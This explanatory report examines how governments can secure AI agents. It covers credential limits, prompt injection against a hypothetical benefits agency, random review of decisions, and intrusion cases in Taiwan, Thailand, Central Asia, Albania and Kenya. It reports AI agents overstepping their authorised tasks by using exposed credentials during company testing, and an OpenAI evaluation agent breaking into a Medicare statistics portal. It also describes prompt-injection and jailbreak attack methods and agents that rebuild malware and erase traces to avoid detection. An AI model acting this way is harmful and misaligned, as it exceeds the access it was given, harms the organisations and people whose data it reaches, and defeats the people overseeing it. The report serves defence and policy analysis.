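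The most awkward difference is that someone can manipulate an agent into using its legitimate access on their behalf. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it has real authority but acts for someone who has none. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the benefits agency, the instructions might be in a document attached to a claim, and the agent might include another claimant's details in its reply.

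Much of the credential life cycle doesn't help when someone tricks an agent into misusing its access. The token never leaves the secrets manager, the request comes from the right machine, and rotating the token changes nothing because the agent gets the new one. Limits on what the agent can do with the token still work. An agent that can open only today's claims can't be tricked into opening others, and one that can't send email outside the agency will have trouble leaking what it reads. An agency that can do only one part of the cycle well should therefore probably choose these limits.

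### Agents that found other people's credentials

According to an advisory of 15 October 2026 in *Advisories*, published by India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, AI companies voluntarily reported that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in application settings and public code, and through cloud roles with excessive permissions. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material. These actions went beyond the tasks that their testers had authorised.

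None of the organisations noticed the incidents, which the companies found in their internal reviews. The agents also found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so it evidently still worked after the first.

The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) notes that CERT-In's advisory does not name the AI companies or the organisations, give any numbers, or say whether the companies kept the data or whether anyone told the affected organisations. So "none noticed" could refer to three organisations or thirty, and all of them may have been private companies. The incidents don't show that agents entered a government system, although some ministries surely make the same mistakes.

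The benefits agency plans to give its agent a narrow token with a cap, but if the agent can also read an old administrator password in a shared folder, it might use that too. This could happen without an attacker. CERT-In described agents that were trying to complete a task and took a route that was open to them. The limits on the agent's own token therefore do little until the agency has moved other credentials out of the agent's reach.

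CERT-In's threat hunting found a separate campaign in which criminals used freely available agent tools against Indian organisations. According to CERT-In, the tools cut the time attackers needed to do damage after breaking in from days to a few hours. The attackers also returned within days, on a larger scale, to victims who had fixed only some of the problems. An earlier warning, dated 9 October, concerned digital lenders and payment firms. The Hacker News reports that attackers stole API credentials and sent transfer requests straight to the payment systems, possibly with the help of AI-assisted tools. These requests would have bypassed any checks in the firm's app. For the same reason, the benefits agency's daily payment limit belongs in the payment system and not in the agent.

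All these incidents involved ordinary weaknesses, such as keys in code, payment keys in plain text, forgotten test systems still open to the internet, and missing patches. According to The Hacker News, the remedies CERT-In wants include searching code and its history for credentials, replacing any found, checking from outside that the fix worked, and shutting down unused accounts. The DOGE case lacked the outside check. In a blueprint issued in May, CERT-In (2026) had already identified how long weak credentials stay discoverable as a critical risk factor, which corresponds to the time term in the exposure calculation.

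### The trade in stolen credentials

Google's main account of attackers using AI agents to collect credentials in bulk is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into one organisation's cloud account and used it to run a group of agents that stole thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. CyberInsider notes that defenders may have found the traffic harder to tell from normal activity because it came from the victim's legitimate addresses.

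The time from Friday evening to Monday morning is about ten times as long as six hours. The attacker could also compromise the benefits agency first and use its cloud account to steal from others. In that case, the agency's own records might be untouched while its IP addresses appear in the other victims' logs.

CyberInsider reports that Google also found a server on which someone had organised and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. This is only one collection, and the total doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked or how many came from governments. But the discovery suggests that a leaked key is likely to end up in a list that software checks automatically, so an agency can't assume the leak went unnoticed.

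Stolen access to AI services is valuable in itself, because attackers can use the services at the victim's expense or sell the access to others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands, presumably of dollars. If a government gets its models through a vendor, as Rwanda does, a thief who stole a ministry's access key could use up its credits. A spending limit at the vendor would keep the loss small, but the agent would still stop when the money ran out.

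Attackers don't always need to steal an administrator's credential to gain administrator access. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another case, in which attackers went from one developer's machine to full administrator access to a cloud platform in under 72 hours by abusing the trust between that platform and a service that builds and releases software. Such trust is good practice in principle, since the two services exchange short-lived tokens and nobody has to store a permanent key. But someone still has to decide what the trusted service may do, and here the arrangement allowed too much. An agency that replaces all its permanent keys with automatic tokens can still give a service more access than it should have.

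### What the standards on agent identity assume

The people who write security standards largely agree on the goal. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes responses to a NIST request on securing agents, in which companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare ask for a unique identity for each agent, narrow permissions, and revocation at machine speed. Ericsson compares agents to "new insiders". Some of these companies sell identity products and so have a commercial interest in this advice, but it matches what CERT-In concluded from actual incidents. The respondents see NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents, probably in part because much of the usual advice on proving identity assumes a human with a phone or a fingerprint.

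NIST has yet to publish the practical, agent-specific guide that would help a ministry. Its February 2026 draft, open for comment until 2 April, outlined a possible project to demonstrate, with commercial products, how existing standards could work for agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and in November still described the project as planned. The NIST centre in charge, NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI", for super intelligence, replaces "AI".

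However, the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering already exist, and a ministry could start with them. The last column of the table is inferred from how each standard works.

| Standard | What it would do for an agent | What the agency must already run |
|---|---|---|
| SCIM | Create, update and remove its accounts across systems | A directory of accounts, and applications that accept its instructions |
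| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Give the running program a cryptographic identity | Servers that issue identities, and control over the machines the agent runs on |
| OAuth | Issue tokens that carry limited rights | A server that issues tokens, and databases or gateways that check them |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on who the user is | A single sign-on service |
| NGAC | Decide access from facts about users and records | Up-to-date facts, such as which caseworker has which claim |
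| Model Context Protocol | Connect the agent to tools and data, using OAuth for permission | A maintained connector for each tool |

An agency with a working sign-on service, a complete directory and modern databases could probably adopt most of this by extending what it has. One that keeps accounts separately in each old system, or in a spreadsheet, would have to build those systems first. So the standards will help well-run agencies sooner, and might widen the gap between them and the rest for a while. Agencies will also still need staff to read the logs.

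Booth and colleagues limit the project at first to agents inside an organisation, which the organisation can control and monitor more easily, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Governments will also have to deal with outside agents, since citizens may soon use their own to file claims. A benefits office would then have to work out whether an agent really acts for the claimant.

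### Whether a weak agency can manage

Giving access to an AI agent can be safer than giving it to a clerk, even at an agency that can't control its employees' passwords. Clerks choose bad passwords, reuse them, and type them into fake websites, and in many offices a clerk can open any file all day. An agent can use a token that expires every hour and opens only a day's claims. If the benefits agency moved routine lookups to such an agent and took the same access away from 500 clerks, a thief could steal much less.

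The argument depends on the agency removing the clerks' access. Adding the agent and leaving that access in place is much easier, because removing access takes effort and annoys people. An agency that has never closed the accounts of former staff will probably not remove access from current staff. It would then have 501 accounts that an attacker could use instead of 500. The added risk is small if the agent's access is narrow and large if the agent can open everything at database speed.

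Some tasks can't be done with narrow credentials. An agent that looks for fraud by comparing every claim with every other needs the whole register, and a cap of 2,000 records would make it useless. The agency can sometimes redesign the task so that a fixed program inside the database makes the comparison and gives the agent only the suspicious cases, perhaps 300 a day, to investigate. The agent will then miss patterns that the fixed program doesn't look for, and finding those may be why the agency wanted an agent. If the agency insists on giving an agent access to all 2 million files, it must again rely on someone noticing a theft within hours, even though its three security staff go home at five.

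## Manipulating decisions that pass through an AI system

Narrow credentials limit how much a thief can read or spend, but they do little to stop someone from manipulating a particular decision. A fraudster who gets an agent to approve a false claim doesn't need to steal a token. The agent makes the payment with its own credential, within its daily limit, and the log shows an ordinary approval.

A woman applies to the hypothetical benefits agency for a disability benefit and attaches a scanned letter from her doctor. The agent looks up her income in the tax register, drafts a decision, and prepares a payment. A caseworker checks the draft, the system logs the result, and she can appeal if the agency turns her down.

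### One claim from intake to appeal

The applicant controls the documents she submits at intake, so she can forge a doctor's letter or put a prompt injection in it. An insider could swap one scan for another, and a faulty update to the text-recognition software could drop a digit from every income statement. The agency can catch these problems if it keeps the original files and staff compare some of them with the text the model received, but it would have to call the doctor to detect a good forgery.

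The agent then consults records such as the tax register. If someone has changed the applicant's income there from 30,000 dollars to 3,000, the model will apply the rules correctly to a false figure, and a caseworker who checks the same register won't notice the error. An outsider needs a stolen login to make that change, but a tax clerk may be able to use their own. A botched data migration could introduce similar errors into thousands of people's records at once. The tax office can find such changes if it keeps a history of who altered each record and why. The benefits agency usually can't, so the reliability of its decisions depends on the tax office's security.

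An agent's decisions can change when a vendor replaces its model with a newer version that applies an ambiguous rule differently, or when an insider edits its standing instructions, which are text. One defence is to keep a set of old cases with known answers and rerun them after every change. If an update wrongly flips 2 per cent of decisions, a set of 200 cases has a 98 per cent chance of showing at least one flip (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The test won't catch a change that affects only claims containing a rare phrase, so the agency should also require two people to approve any edit to the instructions.

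The agent then makes a tool call, instructing another program to pay, say, 400 dollars a month into a certain account. The caseworker may approve a correct letter while the payment goes to the wrong account. Finance staff can find this by comparing payments with approvals. If the bank made 1,012 payments and officials approved 1,000, 12 payments need explaining. A ministry with poor cybersecurity may still be quite good at this kind of bookkeeping.

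An intruder or insider with administrator rights can delete log entries. A faulty update can also stop the logging, and this may go unnoticed for months because nothing visible breaks. The agency can send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent's administrators can't edit. It can also store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. To help distinguish tampering from honest error, the log should record the model version and the register values at the time of the decision.

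Finally, the applicant can appeal. She knows the truth about her own case and has a reason to complain, so appeals catch wrongful refusals that others missed. They catch almost no wrongful approvals, because applicants rarely appeal decisions in their favor. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) adds that many appeal processes were not designed for algorithmic reasoning, so citizens can't effectively challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

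Someone can also stop the pipeline, or it can fail on its own. An outage is easy to notice, so the government mainly needs staff who can still process claims by hand. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day, the agent normally handles all of them, and caseworkers can process 200 a day without it. A five-day outage leaves a backlog of 4,000 claims. If the agent then handles all new claims while caseworkers process 200 a day from the backlog, clearing it takes another 20 working days.

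### How well defences against prompt injection hold

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Developers filter suspicious text, add warnings, and train models to ignore instructions in documents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, for example by accessing data without authorisation or taking illicit financial actions. The success rate was about 3 per cent, but attackers can easily try many times. The researchers then built a benchmark from the strongest attacks and tried it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most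 of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

Developers' own tests can make defences look much better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules), most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence and adjusted them according to the results, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

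A better approach may be to restrict what injected text can cause. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a policy. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent.

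This is encouraging for an agent that sends emails or moves money, but less so for one that judges claims. CaMeL can stop a doctor's letter from redirecting a payment, but it can't stop the letter from making the second model summarise a mild condition as a severe one, because that involves no forbidden action. In a benefits office, the summary may decide the claim.

These results are from 2025, and current models may well resist the same attacks better. Repeated attempts are also harder against a benefits office than they were in the competition, because an applicant with a verified identity can't easily submit 100 versions of the same claim. But if the agency runs an open-weight model, an attacker can test injections on a private copy and submit only the version that works. The agency should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and check its decisions for them.

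### Checking a random sample

Suppose reviewers check a random 5 per cent of approvals and recognise every false one they see. Each false approval then has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the check, and the probability that all of them escape is

(1 − share checked × share recognised)ⁿ

where n is the number of false approvals. Ten false approvals all escape with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and forty with probability 0.13. So a small fraud will probably succeed, while a larger or longer one probably won't. Ten false approvals a month for four months carry the same risk as forty at once.

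| False approvals | 5% checked, all recognised | 5% checked, half recognised | 26% checked, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.36 | Below 0.001 |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten manipulated approvals, reviewers have to check about 26 per cent of all approvals. If an agency approves 1,000 benefit claims a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, checking 5 per cent takes 12.5 hours a week and checking 26 per cent takes 65 hours, or nearly two full-time reviewers. Many agencies can afford that, and the reviewers need to know benefits law but don't need cybersecurity expertise.

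The calculation fails if the attacker can influence which cases reviewers see. If the agency reviews only the claims the agent marks as uncertain, text that tricks the agent into approving a claim can probably also make it report high confidence. If reviewers check everything above 1,000 dollars, a fraudster will claim 990. If caseworkers choose the files themselves, a corrupt one will choose harmless files. In each case, all forty false approvals can go undetected while the agency's checks find nothing wrong. A program that neither the agent nor the caseworkers can influence should therefore draw a random sample after the decisions are final. The agency can review large or odd claims in addition to that sample.

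A reviewer who finds one false approval and treats it as an isolated mistake leaves any others from the same attack in place. The agency needs to search for claims that share the same bank account, doctor or wording, which it can do only if the log is complete. It also has to sample refusals separately, because a sample of approvals won't reveal an attacker who wants to deny benefits to certain people.

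### What human reviewers can and can't catch

Reviewers rarely recognise every false approval. A caseworker can spot a contradiction in the file, an implausible amount, or a clinic that closed years ago, but will miss an altered register entry, a document that the agent left out of its summary, or a pattern spread across ten colleagues' cases.

A caseworker who approves 120 drafts in an eight-hour day also has only four minutes for each, which isn't enough to phone a doctor. Salahuddin and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, as another cause of bad benefit decisions, even when the AI works as designed. Their typology draws on existing literature and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in any particular office. An agency could measure it by planting false claims in the queue. If reviewers catch 12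 of 20, the share recognised is about 0.6, which the agency can use in the formula.

The German officials Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described conditions in which such checks tend to weaken over time. Staff outside digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. Their agencies mostly review a project when it starts or changes. The officials' examples didn't include a vendor switching to a new model version, so a change that affects every decision might not prompt a review.

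Schmitz and colleagues want much of the oversight to move to the departments whose work the agents do, with interfaces that use the officials' own terms instead of technical metrics. This seems right for most errors, since a benefits caseworker is more likely than a security analyst to notice that a disability rating makes no sense. But if caseworkers are the only overseers, nobody is looking for tampering. Schmitz and colleagues expect that some central oversight will have to remain, but their reason is that the technology may influence how the officials who oversee it use their discretion.

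Having caseworkers skim every draft and thoroughly check a random few would probably work better than asking them to scrutinise everything. The thorough checks should compare the draft with the original documents and, where possible, with a source the agent didn't use.

### Albania

Albania plans to use an AI system in awarding public contracts, a few years after attackers shut down much of its online government. The attack began on the afternoon of 15 July 2022, according to the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's IT systems. Global Voices reports that Albanians lost access to scores of government services when the main servers went down.

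CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a summary of a joint advisory with the FBI, reports that the intruders first gained access about 14 months before their destructive attack. They periodically copied email during that time, then used ransomware and disk-wiping software. The summary doesn't mention altered records, but intruders with such long access might have been able to change some, and that would have been much harder to notice than wiped disks. Albania broke off relations with Iran, and in September further attacks disrupted police and border control networks, according to The Cipher Brief.

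Foreign governments paid for much of the rebuilding. *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (Cyber National Mission Force, 2023) describes how a US military team spent three months searching for intruders on networks Albania chose, then handed over its findings. The United States also backed a new response centre as part of a $50 million programme, SeeNews reports. A European Union project helped the national cybersecurity authority move from comparing logins by hand across disconnected systems to central, continuous monitoring, according to EEAS's *Cybersecurity in Albania in a new era*. The e-Governance Academy, whose own index gave Albania 92.50 in March 2026, ran the project.

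The improvement didn't reach everyone. In November 2024 the authority inspected the systems of the Municipality of Tirana, found three weak points, and emailed a warning. The authority's director told reporters that the municipality did nothing. On 20 June 2025 an attack took down more than 50 municipal services and 2,726 computers, according to Politiko's *The warned cyberattack on Tirana Municipality brings back security concerns*. The acting mayor said that no data was lost. The director said public institutions had invested more than $35 million in security and that the investments had worked, citing 14 attacks that various institutions repelled in the first half of 2025. But the director added that many institutions outside critical infrastructure lacked money or staff. DCAF likewise describes a small pool of specialists who depend on outside help.

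Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced on 11 September 2025 that Diella, a virtual assistant launched that January, would become minister for public procurement. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise of public tenders "100% free of corruption". Jakes's *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* reports, however, that Diella was still helping citizens apply for documents in early 2026.

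Diella apparently still doesn't evaluate bids. In November 2026, Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will oversee technical specifications, spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while people will make the decisions. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, indicates that a second assistant, Gjoni, will follow. The timetable is unclear. In October the economy minister said AI would enter procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, but the Media and Information Agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the autumn of the following year.

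Under the plan, a company will no longer have to collect papers for a bid, because Diella will assemble its file from more than 40 public registers. This removes a lot of bureaucracy and makes forged papers less useful, but a false entry in any one register could sway a contract. Assuming, for illustration, that each of 40 registers has a 1 per cent chance a year of undetected tampering, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is affected in a given year is 33 per cent. The risk grows with the number of registers, so each one needs a change history.

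Insiders are the bigger worry. *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that in December 2025 prosecutors accused the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders. Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the director and deputy director but indicted nobody, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026). The tenders under investigation do not include Diella's development. Mirlinda Karçanaj, the director at the time of the arrests, had also led the agency when the US team came to search its networks.

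If the allegations are true, defences against foreign hackers would not have protected Diella from the people best placed to change its instructions, data or logs. Storing a log with a body outside AKSHI would help. Appeals would also help, because losing bidders, unlike most benefit claimants, have a reason to challenge a wrongful award to someone else. But prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to force him to drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

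People already rig tenders, so a system with an audit trail, such as Diella, might do better. Albania's progress so far, however, came before Diella had any part in evaluating bids. Rama said that contracts awarded by direct negotiation, with no competition, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year.

### Kenya's health insurer

An AI system can also produce wrong decisions on a large scale without an attacker. Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority (SHA), uses an AI model to set each household's yearly contribution. Volunteers help people answer dozens of questions about their homes, such as what the roof is made of and whether they own a radio, and the model uses the answers to estimate what the household can afford.

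*Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) found that the model systematically overcharged the poorest and undercharged the well-off. The government had received a warning before the launch. One assessment quoted in the paper called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and recommended managing the risk in the short term instead of improving accuracy.

Somebody had found the error and written it down, but the insurer had no effective way to act on the finding. The people who paid too much were hawkers, day labourers and the unemployed, who often have no payslip to show that the estimate is wrong. Better patching, logging or credentials would not have helped them, and a state with excellent cybersecurity could make the same mistake.

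Other parts of the system have problems too, though not necessarily because of AI. *SHA system glitches disrupt hospitals* (Kahenda) reports that portal downtime and late login codes have disrupted hospitals, and *Cancer patients stranded as SHA approval delays disrupt treatment* (Omollo) reports that cancer patients have missed treatment because approvals came late. False claims have also got through, and *SHA Recovers Millions as Health Facilities Admit to Fraudulent Claims* (Kamau, 2026) reports that hospitals and clinics have voluntarily repaid 278 million shillings. An insurer that is both paying false claims and delaying genuine patients can't solve its problems by making its checks stricter or looser across the board.

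There is some outside correction. In July 2026 Kenya's ombudsman ordered the release of detailed records of payments to hospitals, according to allAfrica's *Ombudsman Orders Release of NHIF, SHA Hospital Payment Records Within 21 Days* (2026). The records may expose hospitals that were paid for services they did not provide. But a household contesting its own contribution needs the answers it gave, the figure the model returned, and an official with the authority to change that figure.

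## Noticing and stopping intrusions carried out by AI agents

Caps on credentials and random checks of decisions limit what an intruder can take or change, but someone still has to notice the intrusion and end it. Detection time is the time from an intruder's or agent's first unauthorised act until the system's owner learns of it. When people broke into government systems by hand, it ranged from days to months. By the summer of 2026, hackers were handing much of the work to AI agents, and in Australia an agent got into a government system without being told to.

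### What an agency needs to catch an intruder

An agency needs logs from every system an intruder could pass through, with a copy somewhere the intruder can't edit. It also needs people to check what the logs show, and small teams easily fall behind. Suppose monitoring software at the hypothetical benefits agency raises 150 alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 25 hours a day, but the three security staff have only 24 working hours a day between them, even if they do nothing else. They will raise the threshold for alarms or stop reading them carefully.

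Successful intrusions can be hard to pick out among the huge number of attacks that fail. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according to Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. Most of these were presumably automated probes that came to nothing.

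Someone on duty also needs the authority to shut systems down. An analyst who sees odd traffic in the payment system at night may have found an intruder or misread a backup job. If the analyst could be fired for a wrong guess, they will probably wait for the director. The agency can settle this in advance by listing what the person on duty may disconnect without approval. The list should include AI agents' credentials, because suspending one by mistake only delays some claims until morning.

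Finally, the agency needs a national CIRT to call. An intruder in one ministry may well be in others, and the CIRT can warn those ministries, help analyse the evidence, and trace how far the intrusion has spread. This works only if the CIRT also knows whom to call at each agency.

### Less time to react

An agency prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to cut off < time the intruder needs

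AI agents shorten the time attackers need to complete an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused the company's model Claude, describes how quickly suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, carried out their attacks. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In a third, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

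These victims were companies, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so a typical intrusion is probably slower. But CERT-In also found that intrusions had sped up, with agent tools cutting attackers' work inside Indian networks from days to a few hours.

Suppose an intruder enters the benefits agency's systems at 23:00 on a Friday and an alarm goes off at once. If one of the three staff is on call, they might need 15 minutes to see the message, 30 minutes to log in and understand it, an hour to reach a manager who can stop payments, and 15 minutes to stop them. This two-hour response would be fast enough to interrupt an AI agent that needs three hours to complete the intrusion. If nobody reads the alarm until 09:00 on Monday, the response starts 58 hours late. That delay is about a ninth of the three weeks a human team might need to work through the network, but 19 times as long as the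 agent's whole intrusion. So a slow security team that coped tolerably with human attackers may not cope with agents.

Some old detection methods also work less well. Security software often recognises malicious programs by comparing them with known ones, so attackers used to have to stop and build new tools once theirs were recognised. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its programs, then modified and rebuilt them until they went undetected. An agency can still watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an account opening thousands of files, because a thief has to open the files however often the tools change.

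### Four days in Taiwan

The best-documented intrusion by agents into a government's systems took place in Taiwan in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, said it recovered the attackers' whole workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers built their system on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or method.

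Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the campaign to 1–4 July. In 12 waves, averaging one every eight hours, the agents started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts, and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Blanchard and Satter report that the records came from the justice ministry and that the agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Tenable says the operation also reached seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system, though scanning a network is very different from getting into it.

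These figures all come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times, which Dream had briefed, identified the targets as Taiwanese. The day after Dream published, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had hit government agencies in July. It said that its monitoring units had detected the attacks, that alerts to agencies began on 20 July, and that the affected agencies had dealt with the problem. The ministry's statement, as Blanchard and Satter report it, gave no numbers and did not mention China, which some experts suspect.

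The ministry's account is more favourable to the defenders than Dream's, and both could be accurate. The monitoring units may have noticed something on the first day. But the first alerts went out 16 days after the last wave that Dream documented, too late to help other agencies keep these agents out, though they could still help them check for traces. "Dealt with" may mean that officials reset 85 passwords, which does nothing about the personnel records.

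The sources also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. SecureWorld's title calls it fully autonomous, but the ministry said the hackers combined manual work with agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator still chose the target and set the objective. This hardly matters for detection, because if a person picks the target and eight agents then work through four nights, defenders still have to deal with the agents' pace.

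### Found on the attackers' own servers

Nobody in Thailand's government is known to have noticed the AI agent in its finance ministry. The security firm Hunt.io found hundreds of files that the attackers had left publicly accessible on their own server while the intrusion was still going on. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the files included stolen logins, scripts written for the ministry's internal systems, and the agent's logs. The agent was again Hermes, running in a mode that let it act without human approval. It searched files, explored the network and looked for ways to gain more privileges.

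Hunt.io traced the activity back to mid-to-late June or earlier and told ThaiCERT, the national CIRT, on 15 July. Unless the ministry had found the intruders itself, detection took about three weeks or more. Hunt.io found no sign that data had left the ministry. It did not determine how the attackers got in or name a group, but it thought the operators spoke Chinese.

The finance ministry has not publicly acknowledged the incident and did not answer The Record's questions, so the account of the intrusion into its network rests on Hunt.io alone. ThaiCERT did publish a warning about attackers using Hermes, and in late July the Thai SEC, the country's securities regulator, passed it on to technology executives at securities and digital-asset firms. Cybersecurity officials promised stronger defences against AI agents without mentioning the ministry. According to ThaiCERT, the national cyber agency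 and the finance ministry had signed an agreement on 22 December 2025 to strengthen the security of the country's fiscal systems. The agreement may do a lot of good in time, but six months after it was signed, a foreign company still had to tell Thailand about the intrusion.

The Central Asian case came to light in the same way. CloudSEK, a security firm based in Singapore, found an exposed server belonging to the hacking group Silent Lynx. It held more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, tools and records of an AI agent's activity. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an operator who instructed the agent in Russian from a phone, through Telegram. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of the intrusion.

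The group had extensive access to Tajikistan's national railway network from at least mid-August to early October. One railway employee's login also gave it access to the platform that Tajik ministries use to exchange official letters. From there, the group downloaded thousands of documents that the defence ministry had received or processed in 2026, along with correspondence of the National Guard and the state security committee. It isn't clear why a railway employee's account gave access to defence papers. An alarm for accounts that download unusual numbers of documents would probably have detected the downloads, provided that the agent couldn't access the log.

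CloudSEK also found signs that the group had compromised a server for Uzbekistan's forest-management platform. It found files imitating official documents from Turkmenistan, apparently in preparation for another campaign, but did not establish whether any attack on Turkmenistan succeeded. The firm has only medium confidence in the link to Kazakhstan, which it bases on the language used and on test connections from a residential internet provider there, though earlier research by others had also placed the group in Kazakhstan. Nothing ties the group to the Kazakh government. The findings rest on CloudSEK's work, and Antoniuk includes no response from any of the governments involved.

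### Found by the model's developer

Anthropic learned of a breach at the technology authority of an unnamed North African government because the attackers were using Anthropic's product. They were the same espionage group that had its agents rebuild their own tools, and most of their targets were Ukrainian or European. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

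The group used stolen remote-access credentials to take over the server that managed the authority's accounts. The attackers then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. Multi-factor authentication might have stopped them at the first step, as it might have in Costa Rica, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the authority used it.

Anthropic dates the breach only to the period its report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The company says it disrupted each operation it describes and shared intelligence with authorities and industry "where appropriate", but it's unclear whether this government heard from Anthropic, found the intruders itself, or read about them in September. No government has publicly identified itself as the victim, and the account depends on Anthropic's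 reporting. Anthropic is unusually well placed to know what its own model did, but it can't see everything the attackers did with other tools.

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) reports that about 45 African governments now run digital systems for public services. In South Africa, one of the continent's leaders in AI, banks and government branches may share information about threats informally, but systematic sharing is slow. The state's Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre, promised a decade ago, does not yet exist.

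### An intrusion without an attacker

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by the agency Services Australia. It made the server carry out its instructions, and it read internal files and settings and left a small test file. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

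The documents allow an unusually exact timeline:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
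| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it | 88 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.

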